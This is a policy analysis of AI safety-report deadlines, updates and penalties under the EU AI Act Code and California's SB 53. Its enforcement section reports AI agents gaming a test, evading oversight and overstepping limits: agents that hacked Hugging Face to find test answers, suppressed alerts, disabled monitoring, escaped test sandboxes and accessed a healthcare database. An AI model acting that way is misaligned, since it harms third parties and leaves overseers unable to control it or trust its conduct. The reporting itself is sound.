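A report can therefore go out of date while the model stays the same. If researchers found a much better way to measure whether models can help with biological weapons, Alder might have to revise a report on a model it hadn't changed in months. California's duty wouldn't apply, because Alder wouldn't be deploying anything new.

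In such cases the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. But if its own deliberate change triggers the update, the signatory must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

The AI Office may see an updated report after customers get the new version of the model, because a signatory has five business days after confirming the update to give the Office access. If Alder confirms an update on Friday 11 June 2027 and releases the new version on Monday 14 June, the Office need not receive the report until Friday 18 June. The 15-day extension for first reports is also available for updates.

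The signatory makes the first judgment about whether a change is serious enough. To inform that judgment, the Code requires the signatory to run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger might be a certain amount of extra training or a wider group of users. If the results are worrying, the signatory does a fuller assessment. This is a reasonable answer to the main problem with a risk test, because a developer can use the lighter tests to decide whether it needs the fuller assessment.

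### The six-month renewal and its exceptions

A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. Alder delivered its first report on 20 April 2027, so the next would be due by 20 October unless Alder updated it sooner.

The signatory can skip the renewal in three cases, including when the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, and when the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. The Code doesn't specify what happens if that launch is delayed, but presumably the renewal becomes due.

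The remaining exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The signatory has to compare it with the reference model on each systemic risk the signatory has identified, so a model that poses less biological risk but more hacking risk doesn't qualify. Under any of the exceptions, the signatory must still update a report when something undermines its conclusions, which might include a serious incident caused by a "similarly safe" model.

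The renewal helps with gradual change, because the signatory has to compare the model with the one it last reported on. That comparison would reveal Alder's rise from 20 to 38 per cent by October at the latest, even if Alder had judged each monthly update too small to matter. Each updated report must also include a changelog with the version number, the date of the change and the reasons for it. The Code only requires signatories to give the changelog to the AI Office, though publishing it would make it much easier to check whether documentation kept up with a model.

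The six-month rule may seldom apply to companies that release models quickly. If a developer replaces a model with a stronger one after four months, the older model may no longer be among the developer's most capable when its documentation would be due for renewal, though many customers may still be using it.

Anthropic makes a broader promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. It commits to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Covering every model on a fixed schedule avoids arguments about which update was substantial, but a change made just after one report may not be covered for months.

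### How developers describe their own tests

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the European Code. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. The framework doesn't use that phrase, and it sets out when OpenAI will update a Model Report only for models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI could argue that "Model Report" and "transparency report" are two names for the same document, so one test covers both, but readers would still have to infer how it applies in California.

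OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's. Every six months, OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models, whereas the Code requires an update unless an exception applies. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't *materially* changed, but the Code's similar exception doesn't apply if the model's tendencies or tools have changed. OpenAI's wording comes from a public summary of its European framework, so the version the AI Office has may be stricter.

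xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year. When xAI releases an updated model, it "may" run smaller tests to decide whether the report needs updating. That is compatible with the Code only if xAI does more than its framework promises, because the Code requires a full assessment before any deliberate change that triggers an update.

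Google's test is clearer. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, the company assesses a model's risks before the first external deployment, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Outsiders can partly check this, since Google usually advertises such improvements. Because the test is about capability, it would be less useful for a change that weakened a safeguard. Google has since issued version 3.1, which adds lower capability levels that trigger an assessment before a risk reaches a critical level, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

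Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to update their system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model. Like California's law, Anthropic's outline of the proposal doesn't define that phrase.

### Three changes to one model

Suppose Alder makes three changes to the model it launched in March 2027, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In May it trains the model briefly to resist a newly discovered jailbreak. In June it spends 4 × 10^24 operations, 2 per cent of the original total, training a variant for programmers. In September it lets the model reason for longer, using ten times as much computing on each answer, without changing the weights.

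| Change | New Californian report? | Updated Model Report under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fix | Probably not | Not for the fix alone, but perhaps for the weakness behind it |
| Coding variant | Probably, if it is much better at hacking | Yes, before release, if its abilities have changed materially |
| Ten times more computing per answer | Unclear | Yes, before release, if its abilities have changed materially |

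The safety fix uses little compute, adds no ability and reduces the risk, so it isn't a substantial change under any of the tests. Alder can release it at once. But if users had already exploited the jailbreak to get help with a weapon, that near miss could require an update to the Model Report even though the fix doesn't. Alder should also check that the fix hasn't made the model worse in other ways, though a lighter test is probably enough.

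Two per cent is a small addition, so a compute test might not require new documentation for the coding variant. A capability or risk test should require it if the variant finds software flaws that the March model missed. The name could matter in California, since selling the variant as a separate product makes it easier to argue that it is a "new frontier model". The name doesn't matter in Europe, where the variant is legally still the same model.

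The rise in computing per answer best shows the difference between the two regimes. The Code lists an increase in computing at the time of use among its examples, so Alder can't argue that the model is unchanged because its weights are unchanged. It could argue this in California, because the law lists only forms of training when it describes how developers modify a model. The attorney general could answer that the law's definition of an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" is broad enough to include the settings that determine how long the model reasons.

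Alder could have avoided the problem by testing the model in March with ten times the usual computing power. Its reports would already describe what the model can do with that much computing power, and the September change might not make them inaccurate.

If another company had made any of these changes, it wouldn't have become a provider under the one-third test. The threshold for this model is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than the coding variant took. The extra computing per answer doesn't count, because the test covers only training.

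### Addenda and separate system cards

Developers have documented variants in different ways. On 15 September 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on real programming tasks. The variant could also work for longer on difficult problems, so it combined the second and third of Alder's changes. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* covers the variant's safeguards, including training against harmful tasks and hidden instructions, and product settings that isolate the model's work and limit its internet access. OpenAI published another addendum in December for GPT-5.2-Codex.

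OpenAI published a separate system card for its next coding model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on 5 February, the day it announced the model. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It told Fortune (2026) that the model had gone through its full testing process. The new rating seems reason enough for a separate card, though California's law had also taken effect five weeks earlier.

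An addendum makes it easy to see what the developer has changed, but a reader also needs the original card and has to work out which of its findings still apply. A separate card is easier to use alone, but a customer who knows the previous model may have to compare two long documents to find the differences, unless the developer lists them.

Either form can probably satisfy California's law, which accepts a report that is part of a larger document. An addendum is riskier because the law requires a report "containing all of the following", a list that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If those facts appear only in the original card, the developer has to argue that the two documents together make one report. It could avoid that argument by repeating them in the addendum and, if it is a large developer, adding new summaries of the risk assessments.

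## Models already on the market when the rules began

Companies that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to document it as the AI Act requires. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, whose late or missing reports drew criticism in 2025, qualify for this extension if they had reached European customers by the 2025 cut-off. The European Commission interprets the extension as also covering most later versions of those models. California doesn't require a report on a model deployed before 2026 unless the developer substantially modifies it.

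### Three dates, a year apart

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model newly placed on the market. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the rules on 2 August 2027.

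The cut-off applies to the date the provider first supplied the model in the EU. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 24 days before the cut-off. If a developer had launched a model in the United States that day but not in the EU until September, the model would count as new and get no extra time.

Article 111(3), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of older models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by August 2027. It sets no intermediate deadline, so although the wording could mean that providers should already be working on their documents, one that started in June 2027 and finished on time would have complied. A European Commission FAQ says more simply that the Act will apply to these models from 2 August 2027. Under either wording, the AI Office can't treat a missing document on Grok 4 as late before then.

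The EU amended Article 111 in 2026 but did not change these dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, postpones the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It replaces the second paragraph of Article 111 and adds a fourth, but does not change the third paragraph or the provision that started the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, mentions no later amendment.

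The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have had the Code of Practice to follow since July 2025. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for their models, according to European Parliament Research, so the Code will probably still be the main guide when the older models come under the rules. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than July 2027. A provider that waits until the last month to comply could therefore be working from a text that is about to change.

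### The first year for companies that signed the Code

New models had no such transition period, but companies that signed the Code could expect lenient treatment until August 2026. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they didn't implement everything immediately. In its answers on the final Code, the Commission left out "necessarily" and added that the Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In both texts, it described such companies as acting in good faith.

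The Commission gives cybersecurity as an example of a measure that takes time. Leniency makes sense there, because a company can't rebuild its defences in three weeks, but the case for it is weaker when a report is late. Suppose a signatory launched a model in September 2025 and gave the AI Office its Model Report six weeks later, without an extension. The Code required the signatory to assess the risks before launch, so it should already have had most of what it needed for the report. The Commission's wording is still broad enough to excuse the delay.

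The European Commission's guidelines still set a firm deadline for notification. Companies were to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if they had trained, were training or were planning a model with systemic risk for later release. Those that expected difficulty with the other duties were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration for those that had never placed such a model on the market.

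The law firm William Fry overstated the difference between signatories and other companies when it warned, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that the approach could create a "two-tier system" in which only signatories were safe from regulators for a year. The Commission couldn't take enforcement action against anyone before August 2026, so companies that hadn't signed were also safe from fines until then. But they lacked the promise of goodwill and could expect more requests for information later, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

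The leniency may have left companies with little reason to hurry. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an official had described larger providers as hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data, and some smaller providers as more forthcoming. This is one official's impression, without figures, but the summary was already mandatory for every new model.

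The good-faith year ended on 2 August 2026. Under its guidelines, the Commission will enforce the rules from then on against providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". The signatory in the example had delivered its report long before then, so the Commission seems unlikely to pursue the six weeks. The AI Office also intends to keep using what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, so the change may have been less abrupt than it sounds.

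### When the records no longer exist

A company that trained a model in 2024 may not have kept the records that the Act now requires, and the Commission's guidelines make some allowance for this. Providers of older models don't have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, if this isn't possible for past actions, if some information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and training data summary. Orrick notes that the final guidelines are more explicit about this than the draft, in which the Commission mainly acknowledged the difficulty and promised that the AI Office would be collaborative.

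The allowance matters most for the summary, because the template requires details that a company would struggle to reconstruct. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) explains that a provider must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by size of content. It must also describe its other sources, including licensed datasets, user data and synthetic data, for every stage of training. If the provider has deleted its scraping logs, it can't produce the list, but it can state that the logs are gone and explain why.

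According to Clifford Chance's summary of the Commission's notice on the template, a provider must publish a new model's summary by the time it places the model on the market. If the provider later trains the model on more data in a way that affects the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to publish their first summary. A provider that kept training such a model after that start date would find it hard to say it lacks records for the new data, since by then it knew what the template required.

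The allowance applies to training data. An allowance for safety tests is less necessary because a company that still has the weights of a 2025 model can test it in 2027, probably with better methods than it had at launch. However, the company can't recreate the discussion that led to the release if nobody took notes.

### A model from May 2025, updated in October

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* sets out two easy cases. If a model and its modified version were both on the market before 2 August 2025, neither has to meet the rules until 2027. If both came later, the rules apply at once. The case is harder when the original model was on the market before that date but the modified version came after it.

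Suppose a developer called Cedar places a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations on the EU market on 12 May 2025, then releases an improved version on 14 October. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether the improved version counts as a new model depends on who did the work and whether it involved a new large pre-training run.

| What happened before the October release | Status of the October version | EU documents due |
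|---|---|---|
| Cedar trained the May model further, with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations | Still the May model | 2 August 2027 |
| Cedar carried out a new large pre-training run and kept the old name | New model | At release in October 2025 |
| Another company trained the May model further, with 1.5 × 10^25 operations | That company is the provider of the modified model | At release, for the modification; 2 August 2027 for Cedar's original |

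Cedar used half as much computing for the further training as for the original model. If another company had done that training, it would have passed the one-third threshold. Clifford Chance points out that in earlier working documents the Commission applied the same threshold to the original provider. Under that rule, Cedar would have had a new model in October 2025, but the Commission dropped the rule in the final guidelines.

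The other company must document its changes in October 2025 and may need to know how Cedar built the model, but Cedar doesn't have to prepare its documentation for downstream companies until August 2027.

If the October version counts as the same model as the May version, Cedar gains almost 22 months in which it doesn't have to give the AI Office technical documentation or publish a summary of the model's training data. It can also keep improving the model. A version released in June 2027 might be far better at hacking than the May 2025 version, and the Act would still give Cedar until August to document it.

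Cedar has less to gain from calling the October version new. It would have to document that version immediately and the May version by 2027, if it kept selling both. But European companies that build on models might prefer one that came with documentation, and a signatory could have submitted its first Model Report during the lenient year instead of after it.

If Cedar trains the model further, Clifford Chance says only that the guidelines "lend weight to an argument" that the model keeps its extra time, and it recommends looking at all the relevant documents. The guidelines seem clearer than that, because the Commission states that Article 111(3) covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and counts any later development by the same provider as part of that lifecycle.

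The wording of Article 111 also supports the Commission. The second paragraph, on high-risk systems, makes older systems subject to the Act if their designs change significantly. The third paragraph, on general-purpose models, has no such condition, although the same legislators wrote both. The best counterargument is that a much more capable version is no longer the model the company placed on the market in May. The EU's Court of Justice could accept that argument, since the guidelines don't bind it.

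Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is harder to classify. If Cedar distilled its May model into a small one in October, it could describe this as later development of the same model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. But if the small model needed a large pre-training run of its own, it should count as a new model.

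For the same reason, it is easier to name models from before the date than models from after it. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, both from 2026, appear to fall under the rules for new models. But if either came from the same pre-training run as a model OpenAI was already selling in Europe in July 2025, OpenAI could argue that it had until 2027 to comply. Customers can't tell from a version number which pre-training run a model came from, though the AI Office can ask the developer.

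### California has no catch-up date

California's reporting duty began on 1 January 2026 and applies only when a developer deploys a model. A developer that deployed a model in 2025 and does not modify it will therefore never have to publish a report on it under California law, however many people use it.

The report is due for a *new* frontier model, and giving another customer access to an existing model in 2026 doesn't make that model new, even though it is literally "deploying" it. An attorney general who argued otherwise would be asking the courts to add a deadline for existing models, which the legislature left out.

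Suppose Cedar's model had also exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Cedar would not have to publish a report on the May or October version, because it deployed both before the law took effect. If it had released the update in February 2026 instead, and the change was substantial, it would have had to publish a report by that day. In the EU, Cedar would have had until August 2027 to produce the documents for the same February update.

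California's reporting duty never applies to an older model that its developer leaves unchanged, but a European regulator can eventually demand that model's documentation. If the developer keeps improving the model and the changes are substantial, California soon requires a report, while the EU still allows the full two years. Large developers' safety frameworks and the duty to report critical incidents don't depend on a new deployment, so some of California's rules still cover older models.

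The New York and Illinois rules start in January 2027 and have similar wording, so a model deployed before then presumably won't need a report in those states unless its developer substantially modifies it.

### Whether two years was too long

Simmons & Simmons call the transition period "sensible" because companies need considerable time and effort to comply. The publication dates support this view. The Commission published the Code 23 days before the duties began, its guidelines 15 days before and the template for the training-data summary only nine days before. A company whose model was already on sale could hardly have collected the right records while training it. Without a transition, it might have had to withdraw the model from Europe or publish a summary with many gaps.

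The objection to the two-year delay is that a developer may replace a model from early 2025 well before August 2027, so the documents may arrive when few people still need them. The delay could also make the records worse, as staff leave and companies delete old data.

This delay matters less when the developer has already published documentation. OpenAI released a system card with o3, although the Act did not require it to. It released none with GPT-4.1, and a company that built a product on that model in 2025 could wait more than two years before OpenAI had to give it the documentation the Act requires.

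Reconstructing the history of training data may be slow and sometimes impossible, so two years seems reasonable for that. Two years is harder to justify for a description of what a model can and can't do, which a developer could write in weeks. The EU could have set a shorter deadline for these descriptions. In the Omnibus, it gave providers of AI systems already on the market only four months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content.

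The extra time for later versions is the hardest part to defend. In May 2025 Cedar didn't have the final Code or the template, but by October it had both and could have kept the right records from the first day of further training. The Commission could have limited the transition period to versions already on sale on 2 August 2025 and required documents for any later version that was materially more capable.

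## Penalties and enforcement for late or missing documents

By 5 December 2026 no authority had announced a penalty against an AI developer for a late or missing safety report. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Both began questioning developers in the second half of 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November. But those cases concern both AI agents that escaped from tests and companies' statements about their safeguards.

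### Fines and market restrictions in the EU

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover of €500 million or less. That could be more than a start-up earns in a year, but the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

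To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to supply documents on request, supplied misleading ones, refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate, or ignored a measure the Commission had requested. Such measures can include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. Withdrawing a model because its report was five weeks late would be hard to justify. A temporary restriction would be easier to defend if the Commission couldn't tell without the report whether the model was dangerous.

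These powers are poorly suited to punishing a late Model Report, because the deadline is in the Code of Practice, whereas Article 101 provides fines for breaches of the Act. If Alder, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, signed the Code and delivered its Model Report five weeks late, the Commission would have to show that the delay also broke Article 53 or 55, perhaps because Alder hadn't finished assessing the risks before release. It would be simpler for the Commission to formally request the documents, since it could fine Alder for not answering. Alder's deadline would then be the date in the request, which could be months after the release.

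### Who can face a penalty in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit" a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same limit applies if the developer makes a false statement that the law prohibits, doesn't report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

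The law requires publication before or at deployment, so Alder had already failed to publish on the day it deployed the model. Alder could argue that posting its report five weeks later means it didn't fail to publish, but that argument is weak. The later publication would more sensibly reduce the amount of the penalty.

The law doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation. If it is, a report 35 days late could cost the developer $35 million. The more natural reading is that one missing document is one violation, because the penalty clause refers to a failure to publish a document and sets no daily rate.

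SB 53 also places duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and earned $400 million could therefore ignore the deadline without risking a fine under SB 53. The attorney general might still argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The penalties under that law are much smaller, and nobody seems to have tried this argument against an AI developer that missed a report.

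New York's law will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only against large developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed ten times as much. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's is in force yet.

### One missing report at a company with $20 billion in revenue

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue releases a model in 2027 and never writes a safety report on it. The table gives the highest fine the company could face, assuming that a missing report counts as a single violation and that the Commission can prove a breach of the Act.

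| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3 per cent | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005 per cent | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005 per cent | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.015 per cent | 79 minutes |

The maximum European penalty is 600 times the Californian one, but it is much less likely to apply in full. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement, and a single missing document would rarely justify the maximum.

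California's $1 million fine is too low to deter this company by itself. The company earns about $55 million a day, so if a new model raised its sales by 2 per cent, delaying the launch by a day to finish the report would cost $1.1 million in revenue, more than the fine. Bad publicity and the risk of losing a customer who insists on documentation are probably stronger reasons to publish on time. Even for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, the fine is only 0.2 per cent of revenue.

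### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of SB 53

The first big test of California's powers concerned OpenAI's alleged cybersecurity failures, not a publication date. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

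The attack didn't trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents because, according to California, it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but stolen test answers and access to five datasets fall far short of the law's definition of such a risk. OpenAI also didn't owe a transparency report on the experimental models, since it was using them in its own tests and hadn't deployed them.

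A later discovery came closer to the statutory definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether it does.

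### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that predate SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither the caption nor the opening account of the case cites SB 53.

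Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after removing safeguards it builds into its public products. OpenAI had assured the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta says those statements were misleading because agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack and OpenAI had ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

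The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework, SB 53 would seem to allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure. Xinhua reports that Bonta is instead seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants court orders to end the practices.

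The suit has two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the state would have to prove 200 violations by each to collect the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. If the court counted only the roughly 80 occasions on which OpenAI admits losing control of agents during testing, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each customer who received a misleading assurance. Either way, the court's orders would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

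OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The gap is useful mainly as evidence that the company gave people too favourable an impression of its testing. It isn't necessarily a breach of SB 53, because the law requires developers to report only incidents that meet its definition, and to report them to the state, not the public.

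Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the EU, an incomplete answer to a formal request for documents can itself lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. California has to go to court to get the documents or bring a case without them, as Bonta has done.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that all the major AI labs had found the same problem and that the state seemed to be picking on one of them (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The claim that the problem is general has some support. The evaluator METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI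 systems to watch the models they test, or restrain them through prompts (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But this does little to answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself had promised.

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over the general problem the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also opens with incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, so private groups that want a court to act against a developer must sue under another law.

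### The inquiries in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission has also started with incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed such incidents. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

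According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research done before a model goes on the market. That argument is strong for a model that is never released, but weaker if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because the Commission's guidelines treat development from the large pre-training run onwards as part of the model's lifecycle. The Commission could also ask whether the companies' models already on sale, which the Act plainly covers, had similar weaknesses. A formal investigation would let the Commission test these arguments, but opening one would not be a finding that either company broke the law.

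The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

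The Federal Trade Commission relies on its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't enforce SB 53, and no federal law yet requires a safety report, so a late report would interest it mainly if a company had promised customers a date. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Such an order might make an AI developer's voluntary promise about safety testing enforceable.

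### Why incidents and statements came first

A late report seldom harms anyone a prosecutor can name, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which left investigators with a victim, a technical record and public demand for an explanation. The developer can also correct the failure in an afternoon by posting the document, probably long before a case reaches court, leaving a judge little to order.

The available remedies are another reason to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for a civil penalty and doesn't mention court orders. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can order the company to stop a practice, which is more useful to a state that wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. According to Boone, at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, so state lawyers also had practice bringing this kind of claim against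 the company.

Dates can also be hard to prove. In California, the duty may start with a preview for a few customers whom outsiders can't identify. In Europe, companies deliver their Model Reports confidentially, so if one arrived three weeks late, the Commission could settle the matter privately without the public learning of it. The absence of announced penalties therefore doesn't prove that every European report was on time.

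Safety reports still matter in these cases, because a lawyer can compare what a company wrote with what it did. Even the accusation that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether the company followed its framework, not when it published. OpenAI denies the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). This kind of scrutiny may discourage companies from writing detailed reports, because a developer that describes its monitoring in detail gives a prosecutor more to check than one that writes a single vague sentence, and SB 53 accepts very short summaries. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the legal risk of giving details, but only for claims under SB 53.

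It is too early to conclude that authorities will ignore late reports. California's deadline had been in force for eleven months when Bonta sued, and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only three and a half months. The California Attorney General's office also said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with Californian laws more broadly. That work could lead to a case about a missing report, though the small penalty makes such a case a low priority unless the failure to publish hid something serious.

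### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law. It was the first major developer to request changes, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

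OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and the access to the Australian healthcare database probably would too. The false report to the Philadelphia police would not, because nobody's security failed. An attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems would not qualify either, because it involved no third party, although the proposed security rules might cover it.

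A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in the existing deadlines. The 15-day limit for reporting an incident runs from its *discovery*, so it may never begin for a company that doesn't monitor its models. OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. But monitoring alone would not inform the public. To have an effect outside the company, the amendment would also have to lower the reporting threshold so that companies had to tell the state about attacks that injured nobody.

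One objection is that the proposal would suit OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and that the technology executive Darren Kimura suggested competitors might be less able than OpenAI to absorb the costs of new rules. Those costs seem to be real, since OpenAI wrote that its own stricter security had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

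The strength of this objection depends on which developers the amendment would cover. If it applied only above the $500 million revenue threshold, as the duty to publish a framework does, most start-ups would be exempt. The burden would fall on companies somewhat above the threshold, which would need much the same monitoring as OpenAI with a fraction of its income. If the amendment covered every frontier developer, the objection would be much stronger. Either way, the rule isn't a bad one just because OpenAI stands to gain from it, given that OpenAI's unreleased models had just broken into another company.

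Senator Scott Wiener thinks California should have kept SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, according to Pho. He has a good case. SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers before they began training, including being able to shut a model down completely, so it would at least have applied to experimental models. But a written plan might not have stopped agents that OpenAI wasn't watching closely. Newsom's November recommendations would go further than OpenAI's proposal because they call for independent testing during training rather than relying on the developer to monitor itself.

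OpenAI's request, as Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, doesn't include raising the penalty or extending it to smaller developers. Without a higher limit, a large company that neglected its monitoring would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is probably much less than the monitoring would cost.

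## Publication dates after the rules took effect

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, all released in 2026, on the day it announced the first outside access to each model. Anthropic did the same in April for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. Google may have published a week late in February, if an update to its Deep Think mode ran on a model it hadn't yet announced. Critics now complain more about what the reports contain than when they appear. A watchdog group alleges that OpenAI's reports left out the risk ratings described in the framework the company wrote for California's law.

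### Release dates and report dates

A negative lag in the table means that the report came before the release.

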